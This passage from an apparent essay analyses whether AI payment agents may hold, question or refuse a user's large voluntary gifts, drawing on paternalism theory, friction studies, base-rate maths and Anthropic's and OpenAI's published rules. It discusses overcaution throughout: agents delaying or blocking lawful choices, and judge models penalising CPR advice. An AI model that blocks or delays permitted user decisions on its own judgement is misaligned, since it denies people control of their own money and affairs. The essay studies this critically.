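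These rules do not remove every burden on the customer. Her money stays in her account and earns interest, but she can't spend it, so a bank's hold would also stop Mara from using the banking app to get around her agent. The compensation doesn't cover lost opportunities, such as an investment the customer misses because of the delay, and presumably it wouldn't cover the meeting hall for Mara either.

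American brokers can hold money for much longer, but only for some customers. Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, allows a firm to place a temporary hold when it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited a "specified adult", is doing so, or has tried or will try to (FINRA, *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, 2022). CertFuel's guide to the industry's exams, also titled *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, defines a specified adult as anyone aged 65 or over, or any adult with an impairment. The firm must give notice of the hold within two business days.

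The first hold can last 15 business days, and an internal review can extend it to 25. Since March 2022, FINRA has allowed a further 30, for a total of 55 business days, or eleven weeks, but only if the firm has reported the matter to a state regulator or agency or to a court. The age rule also burdens customers who are perfectly alert, because a firm can place a hold on a customer at 66 that it could not have placed on her at 64.

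Both sets of rules require a suspicion that someone else is defrauding or exploiting the customer. A change in the customer's values isn't enough, however sudden. If Mara's agent had evidence that a recruiter was lying to her about where the money would go, a three-day hold would resemble the British one in its grounds as well as its length. It would still fall short of the British rules unless the developer changed version C to release the money as soon as the suspicion cleared, tell Mara promptly why it was holding the payment, and cover any late fees.

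## Does friction improve decisions?

The burdens of a check are worth bearing only if the check does some good. Friction is deliberate delay, effort or questioning between a decision and its execution. Many people expect it to improve decisions. Grossmann's rule-makers, for instance, predicted that a day's wait would make players more cautious, but their prediction isn't evidence that it would. Evidence that friction stops some payments isn't enough either, since a broken button would also stop payments without improving anyone's decisions.

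### Delay, questions and effort

Friction can change what people do in at least three ways. A delay allows time for a passing state to fade, such as anger, exhaustion or the excitement of a retreat. A question can make someone think about a point they had missed. Added effort deters some people because they decide the action is no longer worth the trouble.

Delays and questions can both serve soft paternalism, because each can deal with some of the defects on Feinberg's list. A night's delay helps if Mara is exhausted, and a question helps if she has missed a fact. She can still make the gift afterwards.

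Effort, by contrast, makes acting harder whether or not the choice is voluntary. Suppose the agent makes Mara type a 150-word statement before it will pay. That requirement will stop people who type slowly, have arthritis, or only mildly want to give, though none of this suggests that the choice isn't their own. A mild wish to send £50 to a donkey sanctuary can be entirely voluntary. Meanwhile, a customer with a fraudster on the phone will type whatever he dictates. A developer who relies on effort for the customer's own good must therefore think that she is better off not acting, which is a hard paternalist's reason.

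Effort probably sometimes makes people consider whether they really want something. In those cases the benefit comes from the reflection, and a question might prompt it while requiring less typing.

Most real checks combine these mechanisms. A 72-hour hold lets excitement fade, but it is also a nuisance and may outlast the opportunity Mara wanted to take. A delay of any length filters out only temporary states.

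### Counting cancelled payments

A developer can't count every cancellation during a hold as a prevented mistake. Suppose it holds 1,000 large gifts for 72 hours and 200 customers cancel. Perhaps 60 of them calmed down and changed their minds, 50 found out that the recipient wasn't what they had thought, 40 missed a deadline, and 50 got fed up with the agent. Only the first two groups, 110 customers in all, decided better because of the hold, and a log of cancellations wouldn't distinguish them from the other 90.

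The 800 completed gifts are just as hard to interpret. Some of those customers may still have been under the pressure that made them decide to give. Others may have spent the three days thinking, and given the money with a much better idea of what they were doing. Counting cancellations would miss that improvement in their decisions, because they still gave.

To show that friction improves decisions, a study therefore needs a standard for a good decision that doesn't depend on whether the person went ahead. Such a standard is easier to find in some areas than in others.

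### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and collecting it. States have introduced and dropped these rules at different times, so researchers can compare outcomes in states that changed the law with outcomes in those that didn't.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. After adjusting for differences such as poverty, income and alcohol consumption, it found that waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or roughly 36 fewer a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so people who couldn't get a gun immediately didn't seem to use another weapon instead.

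However, a state that chooses to introduce a waiting period might also be changing its policing. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998, because in 1994 a federal law, the Brady Act, created new five-day waits in 19 states that had not adopted them on their own. The Act also required background checks, so the researchers estimated the effect of those checks separately. Waiting periods were again associated with 17% fewer gun homicides.

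This is a good argument for waiting periods, but mostly not a paternalistic one, because homicide harms others. Suicide is closer to Mara's case, but this study's evidence on it is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% over the full period and by 6% in the Brady years. But the full-period result did not hold up in models that let each state follow its own trend, and results from some models suggested a partial switch to other methods.

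Other researchers have weighed this evidence differently. An earlier edition of the gun-policy review by RAND, an American research organisation, found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce both firearm suicides and total homicides, according to Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*. RAND has since updated the review (RAND, 2026). Moderate is the second-highest rating described in RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). By contrast, *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* accepts that waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides but finds only limited evidence for homicides.

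States with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns. An effect of lower gun ownership could therefore look like an effect of the law in a simple comparison of strict and lax states. For this reason, *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* follows RAND in counting only studies that compare outcomes before and after a law changed.

Even if waiting periods do save lives, the death figures don't show how. Luca and colleagues suggest that the buyer's anger or despair may pass before the gun arrives, that the opportunity to use it may pass, or that someone with a temporary motive may not bother to order a gun at all. Only the first explanation depends on the buyer recovering his judgement. The difference hardly matters for preventing murder, since the killing is prevented either way. It matters a great deal for Mara, because the hold could stop her by losing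 her the meeting hall, whether or not she had reconsidered.

The two delays are also meant to outlast different things. Luca and colleagues describe anger and suicidal impulses as states that tend to pass. They cite research in which domestic violence rose by 10% after the local American football team lost a game it was expected to win. That kind of anger may well be gone within days. Mara's interest in the movement could last for thirty years, and if it does, the agent will learn nothing about it from a hold of any reasonable length.

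### Cooling-off rights and phone apps

Consumer law often gives buyers a short cooling-off period in which they can cancel a contract they have already signed. This is less of a burden than a hold, because the sale goes through unless the buyer cancels, so someone who knows what she wants doesn't have to do anything. But it protects hasty buyers only if they notice their haste and cancel in time.

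The number of buyers who use their right to cancel, like a count of cancelled gifts, is weak evidence of how well the right works. If hardly anyone cancels, most buyers may be happy with what they bought, but they may also have forgotten that they could cancel or, as people often do, grown fonder of the thing after choosing it. If many cancel, the right may have helped them get out of purchases they were pressured into, or they may have ordered carelessly because they knew they could cancel.

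Mara could have a cooling-off right only if the movement agreed to give the money back. If it spends the £40,000 on a hall the same afternoon, there is nothing left to return. An agent that wants to give her time to reconsider may therefore have to delay the payment. This is a reason to consider a hold, but it does not show that a hold would help.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier research on reminders, time limits and delayed access to phone apps. These measures reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, but they also annoyed people. Some of them left people feeling more in control of their phones.

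Success is easier to recognise when someone has installed the app to spend less time on her phone, because she wanted to scroll less and authorised the friction in advance by installing it. Mara never told her agent that she wanted to give less money away, so if it counted each cancelled gift as a success, it would be choosing the goal for her.

It can also be hard to tell which part of an app changes people's behavior. A screen shown before a social media feed might make the user wait a few seconds, show how often they have opened the feed today, and offer a button to turn back. If people then use the feed less, any of the three could be the cause. A developer who borrowed only the delay for a payment agent might leave out the part that worked. Researchers have to test the parts separately, as they have begun to do in recent experiments with AI chatbots.

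### What people do while they wait

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested the effect of delay almost in isolation. They gave 240 American adults three short tasks to do with an AI assistant, such as brainstorming classroom activities or improving an email to a friend. The assistant's replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, but every group used the same underlying model.

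The length of the wait made no detectable difference to how people used the assistant. They sent about as many requests and copied its text about as often. Afterwards, the 140 participants who had noticed a delay described how it had affected them. Only five said they had used the time productively, for example by rereading the instructions or planning the next request. About 7% described the waits as frustrating or disruptive, and the most common response was that the delay had made little or no difference.

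The delay did change what people thought of the assistant. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated its answers as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than those who waited 2 seconds (5.76). Nearly a third of the people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

The delay in this experiment was twenty seconds, not three days, and no participant was giving away their savings. But the result suggests a risk that designers of holds might overlook. If Mara's agent waits before telling her its doubts about the gift, she may give them too much weight because the agent seems to have considered them carefully. The delay would then increase the agent's influence on her without improving her own thinking.

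*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, compared a delay with a requirement to do some thinking. The 398 people analysed each wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another could ask a chatbot to write text from the start. A third group, called "Engage-to-Unlock", began with a chatbot in a teaching mode, and the ordinary mode unlocked only when their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.

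The fourth group is the most useful one for judging version C. Its members also started in the teaching mode, but each was matched with someone in the third group and received the ordinary mode after the same amount of time, however much they had written. Of the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked before they finished, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument for it, including 16 who had written nothing. They had waited as long as their matches without doing the same work. Similarly, a 72-hour hold doesn't ensure that Mara spends any of that time thinking about the gift.

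The Engage-to-Unlock group, who had to engage with the task first, sent their chatbot an average of 7.7 messages, compared with 5.4 in the group that only waited. All participants then judged eight passages about the same topic, some containing errors, without AI help. The Engage-to-Unlock group finished in about 17 minutes and the waiting group in about 20, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Having to form a view first seems to have sped up the later judgements without detectably improving their accuracy.

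Some of the difference could have another cause. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group separately, after the others had finished, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups. A timer fault also kept 14 of the waiting group's 94 members from getting the unlock they were due.

### Being asked, and being made to work

Chen and Gero tested six unusual chatbots, including one that answered only with Socratic questions. Each of their 24 participants wrote short passages with all six, with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. The questioning chatbot made people work harder and nearly doubled the time they took, from about three minutes to six. It also made them feel more strongly that the writing was theirs, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2 for the ordinary chatbot. When they later tried to reproduce what they had written, they remembered about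 twice as much.

This supports the idea that questions prompt people to think, but the questions helped most when people still had thinking to do. One participant liked them because they suggested directions to consider. Another, who had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, found further questions frustrating. If Mara has been reading about the movement since January, she may feel the same when her agent starts asking what generosity means to her.

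Two of the other chatbots mainly made their answers harder to read. One hid each reply after 15 seconds, and the user had to move a slider to see it again. The other showed a reply only while the user held down four keys at once. People didn't send these chatbots more messages than they sent the ordinary one. Some asked for shorter answers that they could read before the text vanished, and one said of the disappearing replies, "I just wrote it myself." Participants relied on the AI less, but partly because it had become tedious to use. One said they were too busy coping with the sudden loss of information to develop any ideas.

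The difference between prompting and deterring also appears in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026). In the first experiment, 29 people asked an AI to write short stories. In the ordinary version, they could send a request of any length immediately. In another version, they had to hold down the send button for up to a minute, but longer requests shortened the wait. In a third, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times.

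The median request grew from 15 words with the ordinary button to 35 when people had to hold the button down and 49 with the slider. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for part of the increase. With the hold-down button, 16 of the 29 people added nothing between their first attempt to send a request and the request they finally sent. One of those 16 had already written enough to avoid the wait, and the other 15 held the button down.

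In a second experiment with 30 new participants, the screen also showed brief suggestions phrased as questions, such as how the relationship between two characters might affect the story. With the hold-down button, 18 people added to their request after first trying to send it, compared with 12 in the first experiment. Most participants appreciated the suggestions, but four found them distracting or annoying. A delay with something to think about seems to have been more productive than a delay alone. If an agent is holding Mara's payment anyway, this supports adding one relevant question. It doesn't show that the question needs a three-day hold to be useful.

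### Whether people put up with it

Users tolerated some of this friction well. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people rated the AI support's disruption to their writing at about 3 out of 7, whether they could use the full chatbot immediately, after a wait, or only after making an argument. Those who had to make an argument first reported more effort than users of the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly more frustration.

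The participants were paid, though, and probably had no strong wish to finish an essay about the four-day week quickly. Their acceptance may be weak evidence of how a customer will react when she is sending her own money and the recipient is waiting. Even with low stakes, all six of Chen and Gero's frictional chatbots increased frustration. Chen and Gero also considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because it risked feeling punitive.

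People respond to friction very differently. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool that sometimes released its ideas one word at a time. Some used the wait to come up with their own ideas. Two disliked the interruptions throughout, and one of them had copied the AI's text word for word when that was easy. Kocaballi and colleagues infer that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it.

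If that is right, it strengthens Conly's objection to easy exits such as the override in version B. But six people are too few to establish it, and the designer who copied the text may instead have known exactly what she wanted from the tool and been right that the delay added nothing. She said that efficiency was a big part of her process.

Some people look for ways around friction instead. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots accepted only requests of at least 20 words. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Both met the requirement without doing the thinking it was supposed to encourage. If a payment agent required users like Mara to explain a gift in 50 words, some would probably pad their explanations too.

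Repetition could make this worse. Many AI agents ask for permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. She may press "yes" before noticing that it concerns her savings. Psychologists call this weakening response "habituation".

A high approval rate would not by itself prove that users have become less attentive. If an agent mostly asks about harmless actions, an attentive user should approve nearly all of them. A better test would include some requests that users should refuse, and check whether they catch fewer of them in the fourth week than in the first. The chatbot experiments can't show whether attention declines over weeks, because each participant's session lasted about an hour or less. One designer in Kocaballi and colleagues' study gave up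 in the final task, saying "This is where I would tap out." But that task came last for everybody and involved cryptic metaphors, so the designer might have disliked it just as much at the start.

Of the four versions of Mara's check, habituation would weaken version A the most, since it helps only if she reads a question and thinks about it. In version B, she might learn to use the override automatically. Version C would still delay her payments, however little attention she gave it. But the more often it delayed payments she was sure about, the more reason she would have to give the agent her instructions three days early, before she had finished deciding.

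### Whether the choice still feels like one's own

None of these studies measured whether people later regarded the outcome as their own choice. The gun studies counted deaths. The chatbot experiments came closer, because participants reported how much a piece of writing felt like theirs. But a person can feel that an essay is her own without having chosen its topic, and can feel that a decision was hers even though a solicitor wrote the document.

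That feeling can also come from effort alone. In Chen and Gero's experiment, it increased even with the two chatbots that only made their answers awkward to read. Joshi and Vogel found that mental demand contributed more to the sense of ownership than any other factor they examined. One of their participants felt a slightly deeper connection to a story after moving the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it". If Mara spends an evening answering her agent's questions, she might feel strongly that the decision is her own, whether she cancels the gift or defends it and gives the money.

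Researchers studying value-stability checks would have to follow people for months, including those who went ahead as well as those who cancelled. They would need to randomly assign some customers to have no check, because otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of the check from differences between people who trigger one and people who don't. They would also have to ask people why they cancelled, because the agent's log would show the same cancelled payment whether the reason was "I realised I'd been swept along" or "I couldn't face another message about it".

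## Setting the trigger and the length of the delay

A delay can only help people whose decisions had something wrong with them, so a developer has to choose which payments the agent will hold and for how long. People often answer the same question differently even when little has happened to them in between. This complicates the obvious trigger for a value-stability check, which is a mismatch between what a customer says today and what she said before.

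### How often answers change anyway

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants completed up to five online sessions, about two days apart. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients each time so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

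Of 1,410 recruits, 404 completed at least three valid sessions. For repeated pairs of patients, they gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured each patient.

People who weighed more features were less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were also modestly less consistent, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. An agent that treats a changed answer as a sign of haste could flag some of its most careful customers.

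The answers also didn't show why people had changed. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle this from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons.

An agent might skip the questions and hold any payment that differs from what it predicts the customer would want. This has a similar problem, because it would probably stop changeable people more often, whether or not anything was wrong. When the researchers trained a model on each participant's choices, one type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable.

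These participants were choosing between strangers in a survey, and their answers didn't affect their own lives. Mara's views about her house deposit may be more stable, because she has had years to think about it, or less stable, because people's hopes for themselves can change faster than their views on transplants. The study also covered days, while her two statements are a year apart. It shows that a check has to allow for noise, but we can't use it to estimate how much noise to expect in a payment app.

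The study's percentages also understate how much noise affects version D. The study compared each answer with the person's most common one, whereas D compares one old answer with one new one, and either could be unusual. If someone gives an unusual answer 8% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers will differ about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92).

Now suppose D asks ten questions and pays only if all ten answers match last year's. A customer whose values haven't changed has a 0.85^10, or about 20%, chance of passing, so D would not pay the other 80%. If its designers allowed up to three mismatches, only about 5% of these customers would fail. But Mara, the kind of customer D was built to stop, would also pass if she had changed only her answers about the house and the movement.

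### Why most of the people stopped may be fine

A better trigger would still stop many people unnecessarily, because most instructions are voluntary. The following example uses invented figures:

- Customers give an agent 1,000 instructions to make large gifts, and 50 of these are not voluntary enough.
- The check catches 80% of those 50.
- It wrongly flags 15% of the other 950.

The check flags 40 instructions correctly and about 143 wrongly, so only about 22% of the people it stops should have been stopped. Yet a developer could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 85% of all instructions correctly.

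The result depends heavily on how common non-voluntary instructions are. If there were five in every 1,000 instead of 50, the same check would flag four correctly and 149 wrongly, so fewer than 3% of the people it stopped would have given a non-voluntary instruction. A developer can't tell from its payment logs how common these instructions are. It would have to interview a random sample of customers, including some the check never flagged, and would still have to judge how voluntary each gift was.

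Adding a second test can help if it doesn't make mistakes in the same cases as the first. Asking Mara the same ten questions again after five minutes wouldn't help, because she would be just as tired and might remember her answers. A second test should check something else, such as whether anyone is telling her what to type or whether she is wrong about what the movement does. The table is based on the assumption that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent.

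| The agent holds a payment if | Rightly held | Wrongly held | Share rightly held | Non-voluntary gifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags it | 40 | 143 | 22% | 10 |
| Both tests flag it | 32 | 21 | 60% | 18 |
| Either test flags it | 48 | 264 | 15% | 2 |

Requiring both tests spares about 120 people a pointless hold, but lets through eight more gifts that weren't voluntary enough. It also keeps the burden of the second test small, because the agent asks its questions only of the 183 people flagged by the first. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a hold causes and how much harm it prevents.

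### When a delay is worth its cost

Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, offer a way to make this comparison. They argue for "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who are making mistakes while costing everyone else little or nothing. On their test, a rule is worthwhile if

$$pB - (1-p)C - I + \Delta\Pi > 0$$

Here $p$ is the share of people prone to the mistake, $B$ is the average benefit to each of them, and $C$ is the average cost to each of the others. $I$ is the cost of running the rule, and $\Delta\Pi$ is the change in firms' profits. For simplicity, the calculations below set $I$ and $\Delta\Pi$ to zero.

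A hold affects only the people the agent flags, so with the first test alone, $p$ is 22%. If each rightly flagged person gains £8,000 on average, the benefit is £1,760 per person held. If the hold costs each wrongly flagged person £50, the cost is £39 per person held, and the benefit of the delay far exceeds its cost. If it costs them £3,000 each, the cost is £2,340 per person held, which is more than the benefit. The delay breaks even when the hold costs each wrongly flagged person about £2,250.

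The lower cost might fit version B, where someone who knows her own mind can use the override, and the higher cost might fit version C, where she may lose the meeting hall. As Conly worried, an easy exit also lets out people who should have waited. But at £50 each, the 143 wrongly flagged people would lose only about £7,000 in total. B would therefore save more than it cost even if 39 of the 40 rightly flagged people overrode it and only one was saved £8,000.

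Both averages can hide large differences between people. An average cost of £3,000 might mean that everybody loses £3,000, or that one person in twenty loses £60,000 and the rest lose nothing. The average benefit has to include the people whom the hold doesn't help, and there is little evidence that waiting improves decisions like Mara's. If only one in four of the rightly flagged people gained £8,000 and the rest gained nothing, the average benefit would be £2,000, and the delay would break even at about £560.

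Whether a second test is worthwhile depends on the cost of wrongly holding someone. At £3,000 per wrongly held person, the first test alone produces a net loss of about £109,000, while requiring both tests produces a net gain of about £193,000. At £50, requiring both is the worse choice, because it gives up £8,000 for each of eight people to spare others a £50 cost. With these figures, the second test becomes worthwhile at about £530. An easy override lowers the cost of a wrongful hold, so an agent that has one can use a cruder trigger than an agent without one.

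### Why passing does not make a check soft

The inequality adds up gains and losses across people, so large gains for 40 customers can outweigh the losses to 143 others. Soft paternalism lets the agent stop a person only if that person's own choice may not be voluntary. At the start of a hold, this condition is met for all 183, because the agent can't yet tell the two groups apart. Once it learns that Mara is one of the 143, the benefit to the 40 is not a soft paternalist reason to keep her waiting.

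A developer also has to decide what counts as a benefit. If D's designers recorded a £40,000 benefit for every customer who ended the year with her savings intact, D would pass easily, even if most of those customers had known exactly what they were doing and still wished they had made the gift. In Camerer and colleagues' terms, $p$ is the share of people who are less than fully rational. It doesn't measure voluntariness, because someone can be less than fully rational and still choose voluntarily enough that others have to respect the choice.

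A soft check can also fail the test. If an agent holds a £60 coach fare for a day purely to find out whether someone is coercing the traveller, its reason is soft paternalist, but the delay may still do more harm than good.

### A standard that rises with the stakes

The worked example assumed that 50 instructions were not voluntary enough. In practice somebody has to decide how voluntary is enough, and Feinberg thought this depends on the stakes. The greater the possible harm and the harder it would be to undo, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone. Feinberg's reason, which Grill (2010) quotes in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, is that the aim is to protect people from "harm that they have not truly chosen to suffer", not to stop every choice made with little thought.

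On this standard, Mara can give the movement £20 on a whim. The agent has less reason to hold a £40,000 payment if the movement must refund it on request for a month than if she can never get it back. A trigger should therefore depend first on the size of the payment, what the customer will have left, and whether she can get the money back. A change in her values should matter only when the potential loss is serious, so the agent should not query every £5 she spends on tea at the movement's meetings.

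A developer could abuse a standard that rises with the stakes by raising it until nobody met it and still calling the check soft. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, makes a similar but broader charge against Feinberg, who held that hard paternalism is unnecessary because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction on conduct that affects only oneself. Pope replies that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. He wants people who rely on hard paternalism to do so openly, so that others can criticise their reasons.

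Pope's dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2003), argues that hard paternalism is justified when seven conditions are all met. They include strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, a high chance of success, and no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism. D would struggle to meet these, since its evidence that the gift will harm Mara is a remark from last year, and it refuses the payment before trying anything milder.

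Arneson also accepts some hard paternalism, because an interference can be very slight while the good at stake is enormous. This could support a short hold on a ruinous gift even if the gift were clearly voluntary. But a developer who takes this view should tell customers that the agent may override them for their own good, rather than claim that it is only making sure they mean it.

A defender of Feinberg can answer the worry about abuse by insisting that any competent adult who wants to make a gift must be able to meet the standard. An agent may still look for better information, a calmer state and more time to think when the gift is larger. A developer could try its check on volunteers who have spent months deciding, know the facts and are under no pressure. If even they can't pass, the check in effect bans the gift.

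### The jump at the threshold

Grill objects that, wherever the threshold lies, a person's own good counts fully as a reason to stop her if she is just below it, but not at all if she is just above it. If the harm is serious, "one further tiny piece of information" can turn an overwhelmingly justified interference into an overwhelmingly unjustified one. If Mara read one more page of the movement's accounts, a hold that was plainly right five minutes earlier could be plainly wrong.

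Grill also doubts that the threshold should depend on risk in the way Feinberg proposed. He compares a carefully planned suicide with a game of Russian roulette between five people. The game is a fifth as risky, so Feinberg would require much less voluntariness from the players, which Grill finds absurd. He thinks the threshold should depend instead on the kind of liberty at stake and its value. This seems right about roulette, but it would be awkward for a payment agent, which would have to judge the value of its customers' choices to decide that £40,000 for a cause deserves more protection than £40,000 for an online casino.

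Grill himself suggests the best reply to the objection about jumps. The person's own good could count less and less as a reason to interfere as her choice becomes more voluntary, instead of ceasing to count at a threshold. He recommends this to anti-paternalists as an improvement, though he notes that it complicates their view and gives paternalistic reasons more room. He would prefer to give up the principle. According to Pope, Feinberg also softened his position, conceding in 1988 that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though very little.

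The gradual version suits a payment agent better than it suits someone watching a suicide attempt, who has to either step in or not. A slight doubt might justify a question, a larger doubt a night's delay, and real signs of pressure a three-day delay. A small change in the evidence would change the delay by a few hours. But when a choice is clearly voluntary enough, the agent has to let it through without any check, or it will be practising hard paternalism in small amounts.

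### When the hold has to end

Soft paternalism permits a delay to settle a doubt, so the delay may last only while it helps do that. The agent should set an end date when the hold begins and tell Mara the date. Otherwise, an agent that never settled its doubt could hold her money until she proved that her choice was voluntary, which in Feinberg's view she should not have to do.

The length of the hold should depend on how quickly the agent's questions identify non-voluntary instructions. In the earlier example of 183 flagged instructions, suppose that the agent identifies 24 of the 40 non-voluntary ones on the first day, six on the second and two on the third. Identifying each one is still worth £8,000, and a day of waiting costs the other 143 people £150 each, or about £21,000 in total. The benefit is £192,000 on the first day, £48,000 on the second and only £16,000 on the third. The third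 day would cost more than it is worth, so the hold should last two days.

This calculation can shorten a hold but can't justify one, for the reasons given about the inequality. It also assumes that each day of delay is equally harmful, which would be wrong for anyone with a deadline.

When the date arrives, the agent shouldn't renew the hold unless it has learned something new, and running the same check again doesn't count. If a check wrongly flags 15% of people each time, and the results are independent, an agent that repeats it every three days for a month will flag about 80% of its ordinary customers at least once. A message showing that a recruiter threatened Mara would be new evidence, and the agent could then set a new date that allows time to look into the threat. It shouldn't extend the hold just because she is annoyed or still ranks the movement first.

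The agent also has to pay early if it learns early that the choice is voluntary enough, since any further delay would be hard paternalism. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what counts as enough, or each good answer may just lead to another question. Version C has an end date but no early release, and adding early release would remove much of what makes it hard paternalism. It would also reduce the burden of the later days, because fewer people would still be waiting.

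Some holds will end with the doubt unresolved. The agent should then make the payment, although a cautious designer may want it to refuse because a test flagged the instruction. In the example, the agent has found 30 of the 40 non-voluntary instructions by the end of the second day. If it has released nobody early, the remaining group contains ten non-voluntary instructions and 143 voluntary ones, so about 6.5% are non-voluntary, compared with 5% of all 1,000 instructions. The agent therefore has only slightly more reason to doubt these customers than it had to doubt any customer before the check began.

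## How existing AI assistants question and delay their users

No AI assistant in general use appears to run a check like version D, in which a payment depends on whether the customer still has last year's priorities. This is hard to confirm because developers don't publish everything about how their products work, and other companies build their own apps on the same models. But assistants already take milder steps for their users' good, such as suggesting a break or asking for confirmation, and two large developers have published rules on when an assistant should defer to its user.

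### What the developers' rules ask for

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the document that guides the behaviour of its assistant Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, says Claude should respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives. It gives the example of a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may raise its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way. By analogy, Mara's agent could mention the house and then pay.

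Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and the "final goals" behind their requests. D's designers might appeal to this, since the house was once Mara's goal. But Anthropic's example of a final goal is working code, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

In the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about users "without being paternalistic", but elsewhere it objects only to being "overly" or "excessively" paternalistic. It also admits that the balance with autonomy is difficult. If only excess is ruled out, a designer still needs to know whether the limit applies to the reason for a check or to the burden it imposes, and the words "overly" and "excessively" don't settle this.

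These rules don't fully determine what an app built on Claude will do. Anthropic calls the companies that build such apps "operators", and Claude should generally follow their restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. A payment company could probably have Claude tell customers that large gifts take 72 hours, since preventing fraud is an obvious reason. It could also build the hold into its own payment software without Claude's cooperation.

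Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude instead of giving it fixed rules. It fears that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. But it accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Predictability matters when an agent checks payments, because if it questions one gift and lets a similar one through, the customer can't tell whether it noticed signs of pressure or disapproved of the cause.

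OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, presents it as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Under the October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should obey users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer, more limited answer. OpenAI's examples of harmful instructions are requests for self-harm instructions and for advice that would help someone carry out a violent act, neither of which resembles a large lawful gift. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, OpenAI said it wanted its models to help people make their own best decisions without steering them.

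The October edition also extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. This is closer to soft paternalism than a stability test would be, because delusions and mania impair judgement no matter how long someone has held the values involved. Still, someone like Mara, three weeks into a movement, may write about sleepless nights, grand plans and giving everything away, and an assistant that reacts to the style of those messages may treat her enthusiasm as a symptom. But the guidance is about how the assistant replies, so it gives no reason to hold her money.

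OpenAI has updated the document twice since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which encourage involving parents and other trusted adults when there are credible risks. Mill's exception for children covers much of that. The update of 18 August 2026 gave more guidance on teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do. None of the changes OpenAI lists makes the model's obedience depend on how long a user has held a value.

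OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap by generating prompts to test more than 100 published rules. When a developer's own model judged whether its answers followed the developer's rules, Anthropic scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

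Developers have since replaced the models and some of the rules, so those scores are mainly of historical interest, but one failure is still instructive. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger was meant to keep the assistant from being overbearing, and it allowed only generic safety advice with a disclaimer. The judging models applied the rule literally and marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, which gave the assistant a reason to withhold help from someone whose heart had stopped.

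### Reminders, confirmations and declining to decide

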